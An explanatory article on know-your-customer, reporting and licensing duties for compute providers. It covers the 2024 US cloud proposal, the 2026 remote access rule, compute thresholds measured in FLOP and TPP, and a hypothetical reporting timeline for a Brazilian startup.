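# Know-your-customer and reporting duties for cloud and data-center operators

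## What are know-your-customer and reporting duties for computing providers?

Know-your-customer and reporting duties for computing providers are legal requirements on companies that rent out computing power. They can require a company to identify its customers, tell a government when a customer trains a very large AI model, and turn some customers away. The term know-your-customer, or KYC, comes from banking, where it refers to procedures for finding out who a client is, who owns it and what risk it poses. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government extend the practice to companies that rent out AI chips.

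The idea of screening cloud customers predates the concern with AI. On January 19, 2021, President Trump, concerned about hackers renting American servers, ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reports on foreign customers who train highly capable AI models. On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a proposed rule based on both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024, "the 2024 cloud proposal").

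By 2026 attention had moved to China. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could often still rent them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on such rentals (the 2026 remote access rule). According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. Hackers, dangerous models and Chinese access to chips are different problems, and a check designed for one may do little about the others.

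### Who is involved when a model is trained on rented chips

Suppose a company wants to train a language model on 10,000 AI chips and owns none. A chipmaker such as NVIDIA designs the chips, has a contract manufacturer produce them, and sells them, usually inside finished servers. Once the servers have shipped, the chipmaker does not routinely see who uses them.

The servers then go into a data center. Its owner supplies the building, electricity and cooling. The owner may also own the servers, or may lease floor space to another company that brings its own.

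The cloud company comes next. It controls the machines, opens accounts on them and bills customers. It sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is processing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their own choice. A chatbot subscription is not IaaS, because the seller has chosen the software. "Compute provider" is the wider term for any company that rents computing power to others, from Amazon and Microsoft to small specialists with a few thousand AI chips.

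A reseller may also buy capacity from a cloud company and sell it on. The cloud company's customer is then the reseller, and the cloud company may never learn who is doing the training.

The AI developer is the company that rents the chips and trains the model. "End users" ordinarily means the people who use the model, but in export law it means the parties that use the *chips*. For rented chips, the end user in this legal sense is usually the developer. BIS uses the term "remote end users" in the same sense.

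A single company can occupy several links of this chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centers, rents them out and trains its own models. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, the fullest early study of compute providers as a point of regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted that the most advanced AI research was taking place at or with the largest cloud companies. They wanted any duties to cover a company's use of its own machines too, because a developer could otherwise avoid those duties by calling its computing "internal".

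A computing cluster is a set of many chips joined by fast networking so that they can work on one task. Ten thousand chips scattered among unconnected sites are of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in the same place, but the 2026 remote access rule already counts linked data centers together.

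A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, whatever name is on the account. The 2024 cloud proposal, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), sets the threshold at 25% of the ownership interests, or "substantial control" regardless of share. Under that definition, a startup headquartered in San Jose has a foreign beneficial owner if a Chinese citizen living in Shenzhen holds 30% of its shares. Other rules can treat the same customer differently, even when everyone tells the truth. The 2026 remote access rule would not cover this startup, because its test is where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company meets that test.

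### Four duties, and who owes them

People often use "KYC" to cover four separate duties that a government might impose on compute providers. These duties fall on different companies, and a law can impose any one of them without the others.

The duty to identify customers falls on the company that opens the account. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, each American IaaS provider would have had to keep a customer identification program, which is a written procedure for collecting and verifying identities. It would also have had to make sure that its foreign resellers kept one. The standard was a "reasonable belief" that the provider knows the customer's true identity. This duty alone does not require the provider to send its records to the government, but officials can ask for them when they have a case.

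**Reporting activity.** A reporting duty requires a company to give the government information without being asked. A cloud company might have to report a customer's training run, or a developer or cluster owner might have to report its own. Heim and colleagues distinguish this from record keeping. They argue that in many cases a provider should keep the information and release it only under existing legal powers such as a warrant, with unprompted reports limited to cases like a large training run. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), a news agency report, describes a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026. The bill would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

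**Refusing or licensing customers.** Export controls make certain transactions illegal without a license from BIS, even if the provider knows exactly who its customer is. Unlike the other duties, this one starts with the data center's suppliers. Under the 2026 remote access rule, it falls on whoever exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. That group lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In practice the data center still has to screen its customers, because its suppliers cannot otherwise tell whether they need a license.

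A duty to **register facilities** applies to the site or its operator, regardless of who the customers are. The banking parallel, which Heim and colleagues mention in a footnote, is the charter a bank must hold before it can accept federally insured deposits. A similar US program is voluntary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centers in specified foreign countries seek approval in advance so that chips could reach them faster. If an operator didn't apply, its suppliers continued to apply for ordinary licenses.

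A single rule can combine several of these. Since January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents case by case. Before that, it presumed it would refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to apply for a license and submit a list of remote end users located in, or with a parent company from, eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer in China must run "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized users from logging in to the chips. Calling all of this "KYC for chips" obscures the difference between the American exporter's duty to report, the Chinese data center's duty to identify its customers, and BIS's decision on whether the sale goes ahead.

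### How to measure a training run

Rules about large training runs need a way of saying how large. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total for a training run is

$$C = N \times H \times U \times T$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *H* the peak speed of each in operations per second, *U* the share of that peak the chips actually achieve, and *T* the time in seconds. *U* is always well below 1, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

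Take the 10,000 chips from above and make them Nvidia H100s. NVIDIA lists the H100's speed at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that figure relies on a shortcut, called sparsity, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Without it the speed is half as high, about 989 trillion. Let the chips achieve 40% of this for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

$$10{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.4 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

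This run falls between two thresholds that recur in law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, uses the same figure. The run comes to about three times the European threshold and less than a third of the American one. The same cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP on its thirtieth day and take about 293 days to reach 10^26.

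The company renting out the chips can work out part of this from its billing records. Egan and Heim point out that providers already bill by the chip-hour, and that chip-hours convert into operations. The bill here would show 21.6 million chip-hours. The provider can't get *U* from the bill, but assuming 100% gives a ceiling of 7.7 × 10^25 operations. If the customer used 16-bit arithmetic, the provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer stayed under 10^26. If the customer trained with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, the ceiling rises to about 1.5 × 10^26 and the bill is no longer sufficient proof.

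Developers can also estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 12.8 trillion tokens gives the same 3.1 × 10^25. An ordinary bill for chip time contains neither number, so a provider cannot use this method unless the customer supplies both.

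Export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. Regulators therefore avoid the argument over number formats that complicates a FLOP count.

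TPP measures how much computing hardware can do per second, while a FLOP count measures how much was actually done, so the two kinds of threshold can catch quite different customers. The 2026 remote access rule applies above a combined 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. A Chinese startup could bring a data center under the licensing rule with a cluster that would take a decade to reach the American training threshold. The rule does not apply to an American developer renting 10,000 chips in Texas, even though that is far above the licensing figure.

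### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Most of the US rules in force are export controls. The general duty to identify foreign cloud customers remains a proposal. AGORA listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and no final version is known. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, never fully took effect. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until it issued the remote access rule in November 2026. In Europe, the duties fall on companies that provide AI models and have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines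 for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

| Rule | Main duty | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Reporting | Revoked January 2025 |
| 2024 cloud proposal (US) | Identification, reporting | Proposed; no final rule known |
| 2024 training-report proposal (US) | Reporting by developers and cluster owners | Proposed; no final rule known |
| SB 1047 (California) | Identification by cluster operators | Vetoed September 2024 |
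| SB 53 (California) | Reporting by developers | Signed September 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (US, 2025) | Licensing | Mostly rescinded November 2026 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Reporting by developers | In force since August 2025 |
| H200 export policy for China (US) | Licensing, with customer screening | In force since January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act (US) | Voluntary reporting | Introduced June 2026 |
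| 2026 remote access rule (US) | Licensing | In force since November 2026 |

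## Why put the checkpoint at the computing provider?

Heim and colleagues argue for regulating through compute providers because chips are easier for a government to count than data and code, which are easily copied. Chips are physical objects that fill buildings and need power and cooling. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or beyond the level of the best existing models, takes thousands or tens of thousands of AI chips. The chips are scarce and expensive, so many developers rent them. Few companies can rent out that many at once, and those companies already record who used which chips and for how long for billing. A government could therefore deal with a handful of companies and learn of a large training run before the model exists, while the customer is still negotiating for the chips.

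Timing matters because a finished model is much harder to control than a training run. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Once copies may exist, it could be impossible to prove that someone has deleted them all.

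### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed to check only customers whose chip use adds up to more than a set number of operations. They suggested starting at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much computation at the time. Providers would count chip-hours continuously, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer who reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team, and they thought most customers would be far below or far above the threshold.

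Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They would lower it if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer operations, and raise it if society became better at coping with advanced AI.

Above the threshold, a provider would collect the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registers, and ask in general terms what the chips were for. It would keep records of the customers it refused as well as those it accepted. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. One possible sign of high risk is being on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive specified US technology. Others are unclear funding sources, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and a request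 for far more computing power than current leading models need.

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. The unit could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, and could impose substantial penalties. They worried that officials would know much less about the technology than the companies they supervised, and hoped that running the scheme would narrow the gap. They also asked for official guidance on antitrust law, since providers would need to share information to catch a customer who split one project among several of them.

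The last part of Egan and Heim's scheme was to bring in other countries. They thought US rules alone would have a significant effect, because American companies own most of the world's large data centers, but that customers who value secrecy would gradually move to providers abroad. They recommended approaching European countries and Japan early, then creating an intergovernmental body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. If persuasion failed, the US could threaten to withhold chips.

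### Why renting allows finer control than selling

A provider can end a customer's access to rented chips by closing the account, but a seller cannot recall a chip once it has reached China. A buyer can also combine chips from many small purchases into a large cluster. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a companion paper by Heim and Egan, adds that providers can measure and limit each customer's use, so a rule can apply only to the heaviest users. For example, the US could let a Chinese university rent 50 chips but not 10,000, whereas a ban on selling the chips to China applies to purchases of any size.

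Closing an account stops further use, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and copied out. To prevent this, the provider has to notice the problem before or during the training run.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, which a bill in Congress proposed in July 2023. They feared that it would cost American companies market share and push China toward its own suppliers. They proposed requiring a license only when organizations on the Entity List used computing above a threshold. The 2026 US remote access rule goes further by covering companies headquartered in China even if they are not on that list.

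### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues gave providers a larger part than Egan and Heim had, and divided it into four roles.

As a *securer*, the provider guards the buildings, machines and networks to keep thieves from stealing a model's weights. Large providers already do this for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues judged these providers' defenses good enough against opportunists but not against persistent experts with ample resources.

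As a *record keeper*, the computing provider stores records of its customers' identities and their use of chips. Investigators could then use these records to trace a harmful model to the company that trained it, much as they use telephone or bank records.

A *verifier* checks what customers claim. Suppose a law requires developers to report any run above 10^26 operations. A customer has used twice that amount but says it trained several small models, none of them reportable. The provider compares this statement with its own usage data and flags a mismatch. How well it can do this without reading the customer's code is less settled than how to calculate total usage from billing data.

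An *enforcer* withholds chips until the customer proves it has notified the government, or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules. Heim and colleagues pointed out that in 2024 no US authority explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might later misuse.

A government can adopt the record-keeping role without the others, and Heim and colleagues reserved enforcement for certain cases. They also wanted oversight of the providers, through spot checks, a register of chip sales and perhaps a licensing system.

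### How the premises look in 2026

Only some AI developers rent their computing from independent cloud companies. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are parts of companies that own enormous amounts of hardware. SpaceX develops models and also rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

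A customer check does nothing when a developer such as Google uses its own chips. Heim and colleagues foresaw this, so they wanted the duties to cover internal use. They also warned that a provider with a financial stake in its customer has unusually strong reasons to collude in false reports, and proposed outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on such partnerships. These are reasonable fixes, but they lose much of the original appeal of checking at the provider, because without an independent company between the developer and the government, the developer reports on itself, subject to audits.

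Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a legal threshold depends on how many companies can host a run of a given size, and that number grows as chips accumulate. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,500 H100s working at 40% of their peak for 90 days, as in the earlier example. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and a provider with 2% of that capacity could host a run of that size. By Epoch AI's count, the first known model above 10^26 operations appeared in February 2025. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

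Egan and Heim's starting point, that there are few providers and few customers, has aged even faster. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The premise still holds for the very largest runs, but it becomes less true each year for runs above any fixed threshold set in law.

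Advance notice has also become harder to get from the biggest customers, because a developer that rents a standing fleet does not place a separate order for each model. On the assumptions above, OpenAI's fleet would perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. Roughly half of its 2025 computing went to serving users, according to Epoch AI, and much of the rest probably went to experiments. The provider sees a customer that is always above the threshold and has to pick out the one training run that matters. Early warning works much better when an unfamiliar company suddenly asks for 30,000 chips.

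### Does the threshold go out of date?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, objected in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful measure of risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Part of the problem is that training is becoming more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in seven months at the fastest.

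Developers have also moved computing out of pre-training, the large initial training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely used less computing to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. The gain came from post-training, which follows pre-training and can teach a model to reason through problems. Epoch estimated that the new techniques achieved the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. It expected training runs to start growing again, because post-training would soon become expensive too.

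A model in use can also perform better by working longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this might let a model below the threshold match one above it, although many current techniques reach a plateau. One proposed fix is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long computation in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds, none of which creates any duty for computing after training.

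In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use a threshold only as an initial filter to choose which models to examine. Tests of the model then help determine what precautions its developer must take. Those tests measure risk better, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Training compute is easy to calculate, an outsider can check it, and a developer who uses less of it to avoid the rule will usually get a weaker model. Regulators can also update the threshold.

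This answers the complaint that the measure is crude better than the complaint that it will go out of date. Heim and Koessler themselves advised leaving post-training out of the count, partly because it usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training. That was sensible in early 2024. Epoch AI later cited an estimate that developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a count that still left it out would miss a growing share of the computation.

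There is also no agreement on where an updated threshold should go. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. The four that give numbers would prohibit training above limits that vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A lower limit covers developers who train more efficiently, but it also covers many more customers and small providers, and the original scheme was attractive because it left them alone.

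The checkpoint can remain useful even after the threshold stops being useful. If dangerous abilities appear only when someone runs a model on a very large scale, that too may require a large cluster, as Barnett notes, and a provider could watch for it. Proponents can't make the same argument about dangers that need little computing at any stage. Egan and Heim conceded that some specialized models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons without needing much computing power. Covering every such model would overwhelm officials with reports, so Egan and Heim left those risks to other safeguards.

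### Three aims that need different checks

Governments have wanted customer checks for at least three purposes, and have sometimes pursued more than one in a single rule. The legal publication Lawfare noted that the 2024 cloud proposal was meant both to improve cybersecurity and to limit China's access to advanced AI hardware.

To catch unknown developers, a government needs advance reports and a high threshold that applies to everyone, including domestic customers and companies using their own chips. Epoch AI can already estimate the leading laboratories' computing power from company disclosures and other outside evidence, so the reports would mainly help to find newcomers and check what known developers report. Newcomers could find computing power to use, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the top laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

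A rule meant to deny computing power to a rival state has to identify who ultimately owns each customer. The size of a single run matters less, because a rival also benefits from small runs and from using finished models. The rule therefore needs a low threshold, must cover resellers and foreign data centers, and must require providers to refuse prohibited customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 argument for customer checks in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Without a duty to check customers, this access went unnoticed until Reuters journalists found it in Chinese procurement documents. A check would have helped only if it had identified the university behind the account.

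A criminal may need only one ordinary server for a few hours, and any threshold based on AI training would exempt that customer. Tracing criminals therefore requires identity checks on small accounts as well as large ones, and records that police can obtain later, but not advance reports on anyone's computing. These checks fall on a vast number of harmless customers, and critics of the 2024 cloud proposal doubted that they would do much against hackers. Heim and colleagues did not defend that part of the proposal and limited their argument to the few customers who use computing power on a frontier scale.

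## What would the 2024 US cloud proposal have required?

The 2024 cloud proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers who need only one ordinary server. A hacker abroad who rents a machine in Virginia can attack American companies from an American internet address, which draws less suspicion than a foreign one. The hacker can sign up under a false name, abandon the machine after a few days and rent another before investigators have the court papers for the first. Some hackers rent through foreign resellers that keep no record of their customers, so a subpoena to the American cloud company produces only the reseller's name.

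In response, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. O'Brien (2021), then the national security adviser, said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". The order called for identity checks on foreign customers. It also let the Commerce Department restrict access to American servers for particular foreign persons, or whole countries, with a record of using them for attacks.

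Commerce asked for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments, which the Bureau of Industry and Security later summarized in the proposal. Commenters generally supported verifying customers, but some thought the rules would fail because capable hackers would get past any identity check. Most expected substantial costs. Others warned that the power to cut off foreign customers would push them toward cloud companies based abroad. The comments also showed that most providers at the time asked customers for an email address and a payment method, with no common practice beyond that. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also expresses support for the goal and doubt that the proposed solutions would work.

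More than two years after that request, Commerce had not proposed a rule. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 then added the training reports and an instruction that American providers make their foreign resellers verify identities too. In a letter to Congress, the White House (2023) presented the AI order as a further step under the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which dates from 2015 and also underlies the 2021 order. That legal basis explains why the proposal covers models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Read literally, this wording leaves out a model that is dangerous only for its biological capabilities.

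### Which companies and which customers

The identification duty would have applied to every "US person" that offers IaaS, whatever its size. Commerce decided against exempting small companies because a hacker can attack from a small provider's server as easily as from a large one's. The duty would have covered free trials, virtual private servers (slices of a machine that cost a few dollars a month), and whole machines rented to one customer. Commerce also included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay a user's traffic through another address. It left out companies that only register domain names. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that the definition covers managed data centers whose computers serve a single client.

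American resellers would have counted as providers, though they could have adopted the identification program of the company they bought from. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies would not have counted. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including them would exceed the executive order, and Commerce agreed. It seems, therefore, that an American cloud company could have served foreigners through a subsidiary abroad that owned its own machines, without anyone having to check those accounts under this rule.

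The proposal would have treated customers as foreign unless they were US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, or anyone located in the United States. A Chinese student living in Boston would have been a US person, as would an American living in Shenzhen. A Delaware company would have been a US person even if foreigners owned all of it, so the provider would also have had to ask about its beneficial owners. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rule would no longer have applied to the account.

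The beneficial-owner test could miss a company owned entirely from abroad. Suppose five investors in Shenzhen each own 20% of a Delaware company and an American in Delaware runs it. No investor reaches 25%, so the company would have no foreign beneficial owner and would count as American unless one of the investors had "substantial control", a term that Commerce left open and asked the public to help define.

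A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Domestic customers would therefore have had to give enough information to show that they were American, even though the provider would have had to verify only foreign customers. Commerce was unsure whether this information would be enough to distinguish domestic customers from foreign ones, and asked for comments on this.

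### What a provider would have collected and checked

For each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have had to obtain at least:

- a full legal name, or every name under which a business operates
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the country whose law it was formed under and the names of its beneficial owners
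- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access

Most of this is ordinary sign-up information, but the access log keeps growing for as long as the account is open. The provider can use it to notice that a customer who claimed to be in Lisbon always logs in from somewhere else. Commerce did not ask for passport or other national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

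Each provider would have chosen how to check its customers, using documents such as a company registration, other evidence, or both. The method had to suit the provider's risks and support the required "reasonable belief". The provider's written program also had to cover failed checks: when to refuse an account, what a customer could do while a check was under way, when to close the account, and how an honest customer could correct a mistake. Commerce wanted verification before the account opened, but it also allowed restricted or closely monitored use in the meantime, and asked whether it should. The answer matters more than the choice of documents when a hacker needs a server for only one afternoon.

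Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and to limit access to employees who needed them. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners. Providers would have had to recheck customer information periodically, but Commerce let them decide how often.

Providers would have sent Commerce an annual certification form rather than these customer files. The form would have described how the provider verified customers and how it detected attacks and large training runs. It would also have listed all foreign resellers and given the number of customers and the number of foreign accounts the provider had failed to verify. For each unverified account, the provider would have had to give the date the account opened and the date it would close if verification never succeeded. A new provider would have had to file the form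 before taking its first foreign customer.

Commerce could have required companies to hand over their written programs within ten days, ordered changes, and asked for an audit. It expected to give companies up to a year to comply after a final rule.

### Foreign resellers

Commerce cannot directly regulate foreign resellers, so the proposal placed duties on the American providers that supply them. A provider could have dealt only with foreign resellers whose identification programs met the same minimum standards. It would have had to collect each reseller's information every year, send it to Commerce, and provide a copy of the reseller's program within ten days if Commerce asked.

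The American provider would also have had to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to stop attacks. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

These rules would have given the American company a reason to choose its resellers carefully, but wouldn't have let it see their customers. It would have known that a reseller in São Paulo had a program and how many accounts the reseller reported as unverified, but it would not routinely have received the names behind the verified accounts. Investigators would still have had to get those names from the reseller under Brazilian law, but the reseller would have had them to give, which is an improvement over 2021.

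### A way out for providers that police abuse

A provider could have asked the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from the identification program if it had an approved system for deterring abuse. The provider would have had to list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, watch for them, and respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or telling the police. Senior management would have had to approve the system, and staff would have needed training in it.

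In deciding whether to grant an exemption, the Secretary would have considered how well the system detected abuse and how closely the provider supervised its resellers. The provider would also have received credit for cooperating with police investigations and for belonging to an industry consortium that pools information about attacks without exposing customers' data. The Secretary would have had to consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, but would have had no deadline for answering and could have revoked an exemption at any time.

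The proposal would have exempted providers from checking customers' identities if they ran a program to detect and deter abuse. This was Commerce's best answer to the complaint that capable hackers get past identity checks, because a provider fooled by a stolen passport at sign-up may still detect the attack traffic the account sends. Even exempt providers would have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large enough AI model, including the customer's name, address, payment details and ultimate owner.

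### Special measures and penalties

Executive Order 13984 also gave Commerce two powers to restrict access, known in the proposal as special measures. Commerce could ban or set conditions on accounts held by a particular foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or of selling them to attackers. It could do the same to everyone in a foreign country where a significant number of people used or sold the services in this way. A measure against a country would affect hospitals and universities there as well as hackers. Before using either power, the Secretary had to weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitiveness. For a country, the Secretary also had to consider how well it cooperated with American investigators. A measure would lapse after a year unless the Secretary renewed it.

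The proposal is inconsistent about how soon these measures would start. Commerce wrote in the preamble that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation would have given providers at least 180 days to comply. Either delay is long compared with the few days that some hackers use a server.

The penalties would have come from the law on economic emergencies. The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violators could have faced fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Violations would have included having no identification program, failing to submit a certification, continuing to work with a reseller that had no program, and failing to report a training run.

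### The report on large training runs

An American provider would have had to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model. The duty would have depended on knowledge, as export law defines it. A company knows something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness from the company's disregard of obvious facts or deliberate failure to look. A provider could not have avoided the duty by telling its sales staff never to ask what 30,000 chips were for, but it would not have been liable merely because a customer had lied convincingly.

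Commerce gave four examples of reportable transactions. In the first, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the credits will go toward a covered model. In the third, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client and realizes partway through that the model will be more capable than planned. In the fourth, the machines are in a building owned by someone else, and the American company doing the training would have to report, but the building's owner would not.

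The proposal left its central definition, that of a covered model, unfinished. A covered model had to have the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model", or other features of concern, along with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce's list of such abilities ranges from finding software vulnerabilities to generating disinformation. A dual-use foundation model is one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing serious risks to security or public health. These criteria are too vague for companies to apply, so Commerce planned to publish exact technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. Commerce said the conditions might include a threshold for the computing used in pre-training, but the draft regulation contains no number. The obvious candidate was the AI order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

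Because of the missing conditions, the draft also doesn't settle whether fine-tuning a very large model would have required a report. "Training" meant any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data. If Commerce had counted all the computing that went into the model, as its remark about pre-training suggests, a foreign company could have triggered a report by fine-tuning a very large open model for a few hours. The same job would have been far too small to report if Commerce had counted only the customer's own run.

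A report would have contained the customer's identity and payment details, an estimate of the number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. It would also have described how the weights would be protected and listed any unauthorized access to the weights or source code in the past four years. A provider knows which chips it has rented out and for how long, but it would have had to get most of the other information from the customer and still certify that the whole report was true, correct and complete. The trade group i2Coalition, in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their models. That would have been fair to providers, but it would have made the report the customer's account of itself, submitted under the provider's name.

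### A startup in Curitiba

This hypothetical example assumes that the rule became final with a threshold of 10^26 operations for the customer's own training run. Araucaria, a startup in Curitiba, Brazil, wants to build a language model. In March it opens an account with Norte, a reseller in São Paulo that buys its capacity from Plainview, an American cloud company.

Norte asks Araucaria for the information on the list. Two founders own 40% and 35% of the company, and a venture fund owns the remaining 25%. Norte also has to identify the individual who controls the fund, because that person controls a quarter of Araucaria. Norte checks the company register and the owners' passports. One founder's passport does not match, so under Norte's written program Araucaria may use only eight chips, with extra monitoring, until the founder sends a corrected copy. Plainview has no contact with Araucaria,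 but it lists Norte among its resellers in its next annual filing with Commerce.

Araucaria runs small experiments through the summer, and nobody reports anything. On September 1 it signs a contract with Norte to use 40,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Araucaria has told Norte's sales team what it plans to do, so Norte has knowledge of a covered transaction from the day of signing. Norte must report to Plainview by September 16, and Plainview must report to Commerce by October 1.

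Araucaria starts training on September 10. If both companies use all the time they have, Commerce learns of the run 21 days in, when it is nearly a quarter complete. Had Araucaria rented directly from Plainview, the deadline would have been September 16. Commerce could get advance notice, since the reporting period starts with the contract, but the customer doesn't have to wait for anyone before it starts training.

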